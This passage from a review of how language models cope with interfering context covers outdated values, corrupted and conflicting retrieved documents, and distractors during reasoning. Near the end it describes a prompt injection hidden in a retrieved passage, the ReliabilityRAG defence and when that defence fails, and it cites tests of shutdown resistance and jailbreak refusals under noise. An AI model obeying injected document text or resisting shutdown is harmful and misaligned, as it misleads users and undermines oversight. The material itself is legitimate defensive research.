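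Wang and Sun describe three stages of error. At low loads, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. At moderate loads, most wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream, and a few had never appeared in it. At high loads, invented values became common, and many of the remaining errors were values from the first few updates.

Later studies found almost no invented values. Chattaraj and Raj classified 9,753 errors on questions about the latest value. In 56.1% the model gave an outdated value of the right key, in 42.5% it gave no value, and in 0.2% it gave a value that appeared nowhere in the stream. In the tests with fixed numbers of lines, Guo and colleagues found that 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were outdated values of the right variable and none were invented.

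Different definitions explain little of this disagreement. Wang and Sun may have counted values from other keys as invented, but these made up only 0.7% of Chattaraj and Raj's errors. But Wang and Sun used slightly higher loads and some very small models, which might invent more values. Their claim that models stop returning plausible candidates at high load needs replication before anyone relies on it.

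The studies also disagree about which outdated value models tend to return. Chattaraj and Raj report a bias towards early values that was strong only at low loads. With more updates, the average position of the wrong values moved to the middle of the stream, as random choice would produce. Guo and colleagues found a bias towards recent values. With four outdated values, 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's outdated answers were the most recent of the four, compared with 25% expected by chance.

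In Chattaraj and Raj's test, more than 97% of the models' errors on questions about the first and latest values came without any sign of uncertainty. On questions about the latest value, 8.6% of the responses that gave no value contained an explicit refusal, and these refusals made up less than 4% of all errors on such questions. There were no refusals on questions about the first value.

### Telling the model to forget

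Wang and Sun tried to reduce interference by inserting instructions into the stream. Telling the model to forget all previous updates to a key improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Errors now clustered around the instruction, as models often returned the values just before it. Telling the model to pay attention to the following updates, or announcing that a new session was starting, also had little effect.

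Another prompt asked models to work out where in the text the answers would be. The models correctly replied that the answers would be at the end, but their accuracy didn't improve.

A simulated task boundary worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant answered with made-up ones. A new user message then introduced the remaining updates as a new task. With this boundary, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45, though accuracy still fell as the load rose. The method works by making the model disregard everything before the boundary, so it would not suit a nurse who also needs to know how a patient's blood pressure has changed.

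### Models with and without a chain of thought

Wang and Sun compared four models with their chain-of-thought versions. Reasoning improved accuracy in only one pair.

| Model without reasoning | Effect of the reasoning version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Worse beyond 12 updates (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Nemotron Super | No difference |
| Nemotron Ultra | Better, but still below Nemotron Super |

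Wang and Sun could compare the reasoning versions only up to about 100 updates, and some only at lower loads, because the models used up their whole output limit on reasoning before they reached an answer. They conclude that knowing where a value is does not help a model retrieve it. The cut-off runs also suggest a more practical problem, because a model that checks the history of all 46 keys in writing has to produce far more text than a model asked about one key. Their test doesn't show whether reasoning would help with a question about a single key.

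### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models streams with 46 keys and 3 to 300 updates per key. They used the same streams to test recall of the first value and the latest value, so any difference between the two has to come from which value the question asked for. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's answers, and drew a new stream for each run.

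On average, the models recalled 94% of the first values at 3 updates and 96% at 50. Their recall fell to 73% at 100 updates, 46% at 200 and 25% at 300. Recall of the latest values fell roughly log-linearly, from 94% at 3 updates to 3% at 300.

Recall of the latest value fell more gradually on average than recall of the first value, but individual runs were less predictable. Runs testing the first value agreed closely, so 5 to 10 of them were enough for a stable average. Runs testing the latest value at 200 or more updates alternated between scores above 85% and below 5%. The average curve for the first value has a long plateau followed by a steep fall, so the smooth decay that Chattaraj and Raj describe fits the agreement between runs better than the shape of the curve.

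To compare models, they calculated an endurance score, which is the area under the accuracy curve on a logarithmic axis:

$$\text{Score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\big(\log_{10}(N+1)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of updates per key and $A(N)$ is the accuracy in percent. A model that is always right scores about 188. A model that gets everything right at 3 updates and nothing right from 10 onwards scores 22, because the area is a triangle with a height of 100 and a width of $\log_{10} 11 - \log_{10} 4 \approx 0.44$. About 59% of the possible score comes from tests with fewer than 50 updates per key, so a model whose accuracy collapses at high update counts can still get a respectable score.

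All 39 models scored higher for first values than for latest values. The gap was largest for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values but 22.0 for latest ones. The six reasoning models averaged 178.0 for first values, compared with 150.3 for the other 33. For latest values, averages calculated from the published scores were about 55 for the reasoning models and 91 for the rest.

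However, although both questions used the same text, first values may have been easier to find, which could account for part of the gap. Each stream opened with one pair for every key, so all 46 first values were together at the top. The latest values were scattered over roughly the last 200 pairs, mixed with outdated ones.

### Scores that do not add up

Some of Chattaraj and Raj's results are hard to explain by interference. GPT-5 has a first-value score of 186.4, the same as o1, which recalled every first value even at 300 updates. But GPT-5's reported accuracy at 300 updates is 38%. If the score is the area under straight lines joining the measured points, a model that was perfect at every lower load and then fell to 38% would score at most 182. Either the score or the 38% must be wrong, unless Chattaraj and Raj calculated the area differently.

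Llama-3.2-3B recalled none of the first values after 3 updates but 76% after 300. The zero is more likely due to a formatting or scoring problem, because more competing material can't plausibly have improved recall that much.

The longest streams have 46 keys with 300 updates each, making 13,800 pairs that take up more than 40,000 tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo is among the 39 models with complete results, but its context holds only about 16,000 tokens. The longest streams can't fit, so its scores at the highest loads don't measure interference.

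The low latest-value scores of reasoning models also need checking. Both o1 and o4-mini scored 22.0, which exactly matches the triangle in the example and suggests that they went from perfect at 3 updates to zero at 10. It would be strange for o1 to lose track of ten values when it could recall the first of 300. It may have reached its output limit or returned answers in the wrong format, but the published error counts pool all the models, so they can't show whether either happened. Until someone examines the individual answers, these scores are weak evidence that reasoning harms recall of the latest value.

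### Why whole runs succeed or fail

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the two-peaked pattern comes from a winner-take-all process, in which attention must go to either early or recent values. They did not examine the internals of any model, and they acknowledge that they proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

The explanation is also incomplete. The model looks up 46 values in each run, and a winner-take-all process could favour the right value for one key and an outdated one for the next. If each lookup were an independent coin toss, about 95% of runs would score between 35% and 65%. For nearly all the answers in a run to be right or wrong together, something has to affect all 46 lookups at once. The model may write its answers as a single list and continue as it began, so that early errors lead to later ones. Alternatively, some near-zero runs may consist mostly of missing answers.

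Guo and colleagues looked inside five open models and found that outdated values drew attention away from the current one, even when the answer was correct. But they asked for only one value at a time, so their tests can't show why 46 answers would fail together.

The two peaks were also very unequal at the highest load. At 300 updates, average accuracy for the latest value was only 3%, so if every model counts equally, at most about 4% of runs can have scored above 85%. Therefore, only a few models can have switched back and forth between success and failure at this load, though more may have done so at somewhat lower loads.

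### Whether larger models do better

Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better. In their analysis of 30 open models, size significantly predicted the endurance score for latest values, but context window length did not. Together, they explained 26% of the differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the differences for first values but only 6% for latest values, which was not statistically significant.

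Their result for latest values depends on guesses about the size of commercial models. They assign 2,500 billion parameters each to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, although the names suggest that the models differ in size. GPT-5 nano scored 21.0 for latest values and GPT-5 scored 99.2. The GPT-4.1 family has the same problem, and its nano version also scored lowest.

Among Llama models, whose sizes are public, the score rose from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then fell to 57.2 at 405 billion. Adding parameters probably helps small models recall the latest value, but the evidence is too mixed to say whether it still helps beyond about 70 billion.

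### Comparison with human memory

Both teams borrowed their tests from psychology and concluded that models differ from people. Wang and Sun cite experiments in which people's recall of the latest value stopped getting worse after a certain number of updates, because people discard outdated associations as they learn new ones, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. Chattaraj and Raj note that new information usually disrupts people's memory of old information more than the reverse, but all 39 models had more trouble with the latest value. They add that the human pattern depends on the type of experiment and can reverse after long practice with the older material.

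Neither team tested people on the same streams. Nobody knows how well a person would recall 46 values after hearing 18,400 pairs, and the studies the teams cite used far smaller tasks. A person in a memory experiment also can't look back at the list, while a model has all of it in its context. A fairer comparison might be with a person who has the list on paper and could find every latest value given enough time.

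Guo and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on human memory, between information that is available and information that a person can access at the moment of recall, but they claim no shared biological mechanism. *Learning to Forget* (2026) goes further and proposes a remedy modelled on how sleep consolidates human memories.

### Tests of newer models

Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and models from 2026. Their highest-load test used 36 long conversations about topics such as meeting rooms and delivery routes. In each conversation, an identifier changed 256 times, and a later message mentioned an outdated identifier and explicitly marked it obsolete. The model had to give the current identifier.

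| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Current value | Outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | At most one sentence | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | At most one sentence | 4 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

GPT-4o got all 36 right when the researchers removed the earlier updates to the identifier, so the outdated values caused its failures. The table shows that some models no longer have the decline Wang and Sun called universal when they have to find just one value. It does not prove that reasoning caused the improvement, because the newer models are better in many ways. No one has published results for the 2026 models on the full 46-key test.

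A harder test used logs from a warehouse with 16 slots, each holding one parcel. Each operation rotated the parcels among two to four slots, so its effect depended on all the previous operations. After 2,048 operations, the model had to say which parcel was in a certain slot. Half of the logs described software releases instead of parcels but followed the same rules. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. In 13 of its failures, Opus named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier, and in the other 9 it hit the output limit before giving an answer. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when they received the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

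Interference alone does not explain these failures. In one, Opus slipped during a long calculation, misreading a single operation after correctly tracing the parcel backwards through 210 moves. Irrelevant operations do seem to make such slips more likely, though the evidence is only a pilot test with four logs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four, then solved them all after the researchers removed the irrelevant operations.

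### From lists to retrieved documents

The task could be easier or harder with retrieved documents than with these lists. In a list, only a value's position shows how recent it is, whereas a clinic's notes also have dates that the model can use to find the latest reading. However, a retriever usually orders passages by their similarity to the question, so the June note may come before the January note. A model that favours the last value would then pick the older January reading.

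These tests can also involve hundreds of values for one key, while a RAG system typically supplies a handful of passages. Most models did well at the lowest loads in both large studies. The results for 200 or 300 updates are more relevant to an agent that keeps a long log in its context.

Guo and colleagues tested some more natural material. In one experiment with 600 conversations, they added a reminder that an earlier preference was no longer current and varied the reminder's distance from the question. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the outdated preference 15% of the time when the reminder was far away and 37% when it was close. GPT-4o never did so. An accurate passage that mentions an old blood pressure only as history could therefore mislead a small model if the system places it next to the question.

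They also gave four reasoning models booking and scheduling tasks in which the requirements changed over time. With the full history in the context, the models chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were cut off, failed or badly formatted, and none was a clear choice based on an old requirement.

In some tasks that involve changing facts, outdated values account for only a minority of errors. On two existing benchmarks, Guo and colleagues counted the wrong answers that exactly matched an earlier state. These made up 25.9% of the errors on Entity Tracking, which asks what is in a box after several moves, and 1.4% of the errors on BABILong, which hides the facts for simple reasoning questions in long texts. Tests with lists of changing values measure one cause of failure precisely, but they can't predict how much of a RAG system's total error comes from it.

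## Question-answering tests with corrupted, conflicting and distracting documents

Question-answering tests use ordinary retrieved passages instead of artificial lists, and researchers alter these passages to see how accuracy changes. In the clinic's file, they could remove the June note, add a passage with a competing number beside it, or change its 128/82 to 182/82. Removing evidence lowers average accuracy roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Adding one distractor usually lowers it by a few points. Replacing a true statement with a false one can cut a model's accuracy by half or more at once, depending on whether the model learned the answer in training and gives it despite the document.

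### Removing the evidence

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested the effect of removing evidence, using 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A retriever fetched two or five short passages per question, and FLAN-T5-base, a small, older model, answered from them. Muthyam replaced each fetched passage with a random one with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. A random passage rarely competes with the evidence, so most of the damage comes from losing the passage it replaces.

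The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one fetched passage came from the right paragraph. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference is "128/82" and the model writes "128/82 in June", $P$ is 1/3, $R$ is 1 and F1 is 0.5.

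| Chance of replacing each passage | Hit rate | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.442 |

If a question depends on one passage, that passage remains with a probability of 0.9 in the first row and 0.7 in the last. Loss of evidence alone should therefore lower the scores to 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 of their starting values. The hit rate fell to 0.79 of its starting value and F1 to 0.81, so interference can explain little of the decline. The scores may have fallen slightly less than predicted because the retriever had fetched two useful passages for some questions.

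The test procedure makes the gradual, rather than abrupt, decline that Muthyam describes almost inevitable. Each question loses its passage independently of the others, so the average score follows the replacement probability, even though any single question either keeps its evidence or loses it completely. At 20% replacement, the standard deviation of F1 across three random seeds was about 0.01, roughly what independent losses across 500 questions would produce.

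Muthyam's replacement rates stop at 30%, which is too low to rule out a threshold at higher rates. If three passages each contain the answer, the chance of losing all three is only 3% at a 30% replacement rate but 51% at 80%. A system with that much duplicate evidence would look safe up to 30% and could still fail quickly at higher rates.

Fetching more passages did not reliably improve answers. Without corruption, going from two passages to five raised the hit rate from 0.726 to 0.834, but F1 peaked at 0.540 with three passages and fell to 0.426 with five. Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the model. However, with passages of 140 tokens, F1 rose from 0.322 with four passages to 0.524 with five, which does not look like steadily growing overload. The prompt put the question after the passages and the system cut off input at 512 tokens, so some long prompts may have lost the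 question.

### Adding distractors beside the evidence

Adding a distractor leaves the gold passage in place, so the model can still find the answer. In an example from Amiraz and colleagues, the question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but only to call that answer a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B received both passages and answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the distractor was replaced with a passage about Willie Nelson's other film songs, the model answered correctly.

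A passage's distracting effect is the probability that a model given only that passage answers instead of abstaining. For the misconception passage, it was 0.97 to 1.00 for the three models with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the effect is largely a property of the passage, because passages rank in a similar order across models. But the size of the effect can still differ greatly between models that share a ranking, so the same set of documents may contain many more hard distractors for a small model than for a large one.

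The researchers also trained two Llama models on hard distractors. They built a training set from 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the examples contained one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half contained only distracting passages. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary search results, with and without reranking. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on new questions.

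| Question set | Relevant passage present: trained on reranked results | Relevant passage present: trained on hard distractors | No relevant passage: trained on reranked results | No relevant passage: trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.2% | 59.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
| PopQA | 75.1% | 71.2% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| TriviaQA | 87.5% | 87.0% | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| WebQA | 59.6% | 59.7% | 30.4% | 36.8% |

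Training on hard distractors improved overall accuracy on three of the four sets, by about 2.5 points each. The gain came entirely from questions without a relevant passage. When a relevant passage was present, the model did slightly worse or about the same. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained more overall, up to 7.6 points on WebQA, and on three of the four sets it also improved when a relevant passage was present.

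The training therefore mostly taught the larger model to ignore misleading passages and answer from parametric knowledge. Half of the training examples rewarded the model for giving an answer that none of its passages contained. Answering this way helps with film trivia but could be dangerous in the clinic. If the June note is missing, the model can't get this patient's blood pressure from parametric knowledge, because no training text contains it, and a made-up reading would be a silent failure.

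### Whether retrieval can do worse than no retrieval

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used whatever a search of Wikipedia returned instead of writing distractors. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 retrieved passages in three different orders. Their no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it:

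$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o} \mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\right],$$

where $f(q,k,o)$ is the correctness of the answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, $f(q,0)$ is the correctness without retrieval, and $Z$ is the number of cases.

All 11 models scored above 80%, meaning that retrieval made the answer worse in fewer than a fifth of cases. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues conclude that developers can use retrieval without worrying much that it will make answers worse, but they warn that the remaining failures matter in high-stakes work.

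The rate understates the harm that retrieval does, because questions the model already got wrong always count as "no degradation". Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. A rate of 85% would mean that retrieval had spoiled 15 answers, half of those the model had right. For a model that starts with 60 correct answers, the same rate would mean a loss of only a quarter. This also explains why some larger models scored lower than smaller ones. They answer more questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval can spoil more of their answers.

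Average accuracy hides these losses. If retrieval ruins 15 answers in 100 and repairs 30 others, the average rises by 15 points, but users will notice the 15 questions that the model used to answer correctly. Cao and colleagues reduced such losses by having the model draft an answer without documents and then adding the draft to the prompt, but this also limited the gains from retrieval.

### Replacing true statements with false ones

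Wikipedia is mostly accurate, so Cao and colleagues' results do not show what happens when documents contain false answers. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested this in *RAGSTRESS* using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They turned 14,042 questions into short reference articles, each containing the question, the four options and a sentence naming the correct one. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 corrupted versions of every article, covering four types of corruption at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious).

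| Corruption | Change to the article | How severity changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual corruption | Names a wrong option as correct | From the most confusable option to a clearly inferior one |
| Contradiction | Keeps the correct answer but adds a claim that another option is correct | From a hedged claim to a bold one |
| Numeric typo | Misprints a number in the correct answer, such as 1000 for 100, but keeps its letter | From a small error to a large one |
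| Relevance poisoning | Adds two or three off-topic sentences | By their distance from the subject |

The 15 conditions were the 12 corrupted ones, clean retrieval, no retrieval and a mixture of all the versions. Five models answered 700 questions in each condition, with five retrieved articles per question except when retrieval was off. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the severity levels.

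| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Relevance poisoning | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
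| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

Models score similarly with clean retrieval because the articles name the correct option and a model only has to copy it. Llama 3.1 8B comes within 1.4 points of Qwen3-32B, despite scoring 41 points lower without retrieval. When the article is false, copying it gives the wrong answer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 99.9% with clean articles to 50.4% under factual corruption, about 27 points below its score without any documents.

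How well a model resisted false articles had little to do with how much it knew. Assuming that all correct answers under factual corruption came from parametric knowledge, Opus 4.6 kept 95% of what it could answer without retrieval, R1 65%, the small Llama model 64%, Sonnet 60% and Qwen 36%. The comparison is rough because the no-retrieval scores may contain errors. Surprisingly, Opus 4.6 scored 8 points below the older Sonnet 4 without retrieval. The scoring program takes the first A, B, C or D in a response as the answer, so it may misread a reply that starts with a sentence.

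A model can correctly override a document only when it has the correct information from another source. If someone changes the June reading to 182/82 and no other note mentions the original, every model that reads the file correctly will give the wrong answer. And when a clinic's protocol differs from common practice, the model should follow the protocol. A high score under factual corruption shows that a model favors what it learned in training over the documents, which may not be what the operator wants.

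The small loss from numeric typos does not carry over to clinical use either. In the benchmark, the model can still choose the right answer letter when the number beside it contains a typo, and answers in subjects such as philosophy rarely contain numbers. When the answer is a number in a patient's file, a typo that changes 128 to 182 is a factual corruption.

### Why greater severity did not mean greater loss

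Accuracy did not fall steadily as the corruption became more severe. Under factual corruption, R1 scored 51.1%, 50.4% and 49.6% at the three levels, and no other model varied by more than 3 points. Models apparently did not reject the clearly inferior options more often than the confusable ones, as they should have if they had checked the article's answer against their own knowledge.

Moderate contradictions did the most harm. Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% with subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. R1, Qwen and Llama also scored lowest on the moderate ones, while Opus stayed near 89% throughout. A moderate contradiction may be the most believable kind because it is neither hedged nor exaggerated. But Claude 3 Haiku wrote every version, and nobody checked whether people would rank their severity the same way, so the lower scores may reflect how Haiku interpreted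 "moderate".

These levels change only how a false claim looks, so they are not steps of interference load. Yang and colleagues name *ClashEval* (2024) as the closest earlier work with graded conflicts. They leave varying the number of corrupted articles among the five to future research. Until someone does this, their benchmark can show a large drop in accuracy but not whether the drop is gradual or sudden.

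The mixture most closely resembles a partly corrupted collection. About 79% of the retrieved articles were corrupted, yet R1 answered 91.3% of the questions correctly. This is weaker evidence of robustness than the 79% suggests, because articles with numeric typos or off-topic sentences still name the correct option. If the search returned all four corrupted types equally often, an average set of five articles contained three that supported only the correct answer, one that supported two answers and one that supported only a wrong answer. Even so, Sonnet 4 scored 4 points lower with the mixture than without retrieval.

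### Groups of opposing documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, varied the number of opposing documents. The dataset contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web passages per question. Four models first answered without documents. For 200 of the questions, Naphade then gave each model up to ten passages that opposed its answer and recorded how many it took to change the answer.

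Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 62.9% of questions, after an average of 1.27 passages. For the average to be that low, at least 73% of the changes must have come after the first passage. The first passage therefore changed at least 46% of all answers, and later passages changed at most another 17%. This resembles the pattern in long contexts, where the first few hard distractors caused much of the decline in performance. A changed answer is not necessarily an error here, because the questions are disputed.

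Repeating one argument seemed to persuade the models more than giving them several different ones. When the passages were paraphrases of a single document, the four models changed 70% to 77% of their answers, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly.

The experiment does not firmly establish that repetition is the cause. A question has fewer than five passages on each side on average, but researchers can generate any number of paraphrases with a model. If the series of paraphrases were longer, they had more chances to change an answer. Distinct documents also did better than paraphrases when the model received only one or two passages. Repetition cannot explain the difference with a single passage, so the rewriting itself or the choice of document must have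 had some effect.

When the context already contained one passage supporting each answer, the models needed more evidence to change their answers, and repetition had less effect, although this was consistent only for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was also slightly more likely (3.5%) to keep its initial answer when the passage supporting it came first.

The models detected conflicts in about 90% of cases and assigned passages to the correct side in at least 76%. But they were poor at explaining their own answers. When Naphade asked Llama which passage would change its answer most if removed, it named the right one only 26% of the time. If a nurse asks the assistant which note its answer depends on, it could therefore name the wrong one.

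Asking for step-by-step reasoning shifted the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. But the prompt asked for this reasoning after the model had answered, so the experiment tested whether the model would revise its answer, not whether reasoning first would help.

Naphade also reports that larger models shift less from their initial answers, but the figures are inconsistent. A curve fitted to ten open models predicts an average shift of about 12 percentage points for a model with 70 billion parameters, whereas the reported shift for Llama-3.1-70B is 0.7 points. The 0.7 figure matches the change in the model's average probability of "yes", in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

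### Selecting documents that agree

A single malicious document can make a model's accuracy collapse. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) replaced one of ten retrieved passages with a prompt injection, which is text that instructs the model, for example, to give a certain answer. On questions about recent news, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 64% to 49% when the injection was in the first passage and to 12% when it was in the last. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 49% with the injection first and to 64% with it last. Mistral-7B's drop to 12% meets the definition of abrupt failure, because adding one bad document, the smallest possible increase, removed most of the accuracy.

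Their defence selects documents before the model writes its final answer:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately and discards documents that don't contain an answer.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. A program finds the largest set of documents without any contradiction. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
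4. The model answers the question again using only that set.

With this defence, Mistral-7B scored 68% and 60% under the two attacks, and GPT-4o-mini scored 70% and 76%. Shen and colleagues also prove that, if at most a fifth of the documents are bad and the contradiction detector's error rates are low enough, the chance of selecting only good documents approaches 100% as the number of documents grows. With a perfect detector, the method works as long as fewer than half are bad.

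With an imperfect detector, protection can fail before half of the documents are bad. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents and the bad ones all support the same false answer. The detector catches every contradiction between a good and a bad document, but it also has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a contradiction between any two good documents. Each false alarm can shrink the largest consistent set of good documents. The following probabilities come from counting the possible patterns of false alarms.

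| Bad documents | Good documents | Chance that the bad set is at least as large as the largest good set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | About 0.1% |
| 4 | 6 | 28% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |

The system almost never fails with three bad documents but often fails with four. This threshold exists because the selection rule always picks the larger set. The curve is flat at first and then drops, whereas the curves for hard distractors are steepest at the start. The defence therefore removes the vulnerability to the first bad document but introduces a sudden failure as more are added.

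For larger searches, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents, and apply the selection rule to the 20 resulting answers. They tested this on Natural Questions with 50 documents, placing the bad ones at the bottom of the ranking. They report decent accuracy with up to 40% bad documents, while an older method based on keyword voting collapsed at a much lower percentage. With the weights from their main tests, however, the lowest 20 documents together have less than 4% of the chance of selection in each draw. The result shows that the method ignores low-ranked documents, as intended, but it is little evidence of how the method would handle 20 bad documents spread across the ranking.

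Agreement between documents is also a poor guide when they are outdated or copied from one another. Each of the three blood-pressure notes in the clinic's file, read alone, gives a different current value. The largest consistent set therefore contains one note, and the program picks whichever the retriever ranked highest. If a hospital letter and an insurance form both repeat January's 152/94, they form the largest set with the January note, and the program discards the June note, even though every document was accurate when it was written.

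## Tests of whether longer reasoning helps or hurts when the context is noisy

A chain of thought gives a model more chances to notice that a document is misleading, but also more chances to adopt its claims, and experiments have found both effects. When Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models to reason for longer about simple questions with irrelevant details, Claude Opus 4 became less accurate while OpenAI's o3 held steady or improved. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured large losses from distractors in seven reasoning models. They attribute part of these losses to longer reasoning, but their evidence for this is correlational.

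### How the same habit can help and hurt

Everything a model writes is added to its context, so if it copies an outdated reading into its reasoning, the copy acts as another distractor.

A simple calculation shows how longer reasoning can both help and hurt the same model. Suppose that at each step, a model that has the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability $e$, and a model that has a wrong answer corrects it with probability $c$. If the model starts with the right answer with probability $p_0$, its chance of being right after $t$ steps is

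$$p_t = p^* + (p_0 - p^*)(1-c-e)^t, \qquad p^* = \frac{c}{c+e}.$$

Longer reasoning moves accuracy towards $p^*$ from either side. With $c = 0.09$ and $e = 0.01$, $p^*$ is 90%. After ten steps, accuracy on hard questions rises from 40% to 73%, while accuracy on easy ones falls from 99% to 93%. If the model never corrects a mistake after writing it down, $c$ is zero and accuracy can only fall. With $e$ still at 0.01, it falls from 99% to 60% after 50 steps.

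Reasoning did little to protect models from changing values or false articles. In the tests with changing values, it helped in only one of Wang and Sun's four pairs. DeepSeek R1 got about half of its answers right in the tests with false articles. Neither set of tests varied how long a given model reasoned.

### Eleven datasets with added noise

Lee and colleagues built the NoisyBench benchmark from 11 existing datasets. Each of its 2,766 questions comes in four versions: without distractors, with random documents, with random chat histories from real users, and with hard distractors. The three question-answering datasets already had hard distractors. For the other datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard distractors and then checked that they neither changed the right answer nor gave it away. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long and came before the question.

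The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in percent.

| Dataset | Task | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Web-search questions | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG | Combining several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue | Combining several facts | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini | Logical reasoning | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
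| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Self-Awareness | Safety: views about itself | 97.9 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 92.1 |
| Survival Instinct | Safety: resistance to shutdown | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench Retail | Customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
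| TauBench Airline | Customer service with tools | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

Five datasets (MultihopRAG, MuSiQue, BBEH-Mini, BBQ and TauBench Retail) account for 86% of the points that Gemini lost when hard distractors were added. Its mathematics score hardly changed, perhaps because the distractors there were much shorter. But DeepSeek R1's score fell from 76.0% to 41.4% on the same mathematics questions, so the pattern differs between models.

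Some of the differences between models may come from the set-up. On MultihopRAG with hard distractors, five of the seven models scored between 26% and 33%, while DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b scored 63% and 72%. These two were the only models the researchers ran through the hosting service Together AI. The untrained Qwen3-30B model scored 28% on this test in the paper's main results but 61% in its training results. A different version of the model or a change in the procedure could explain such a gap.

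Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text alone can get past a model's safeguards, but their examples come from tests with hard distractors. These examples use BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the text does not say who did something. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, they fell only to 90.0% and 87.0%. Gemini's Survival Instinct score supports the claim better, since it fell from 84.4% to 53.7% with random chats.

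A separate test had the opposite result for some models. When researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content, adding random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

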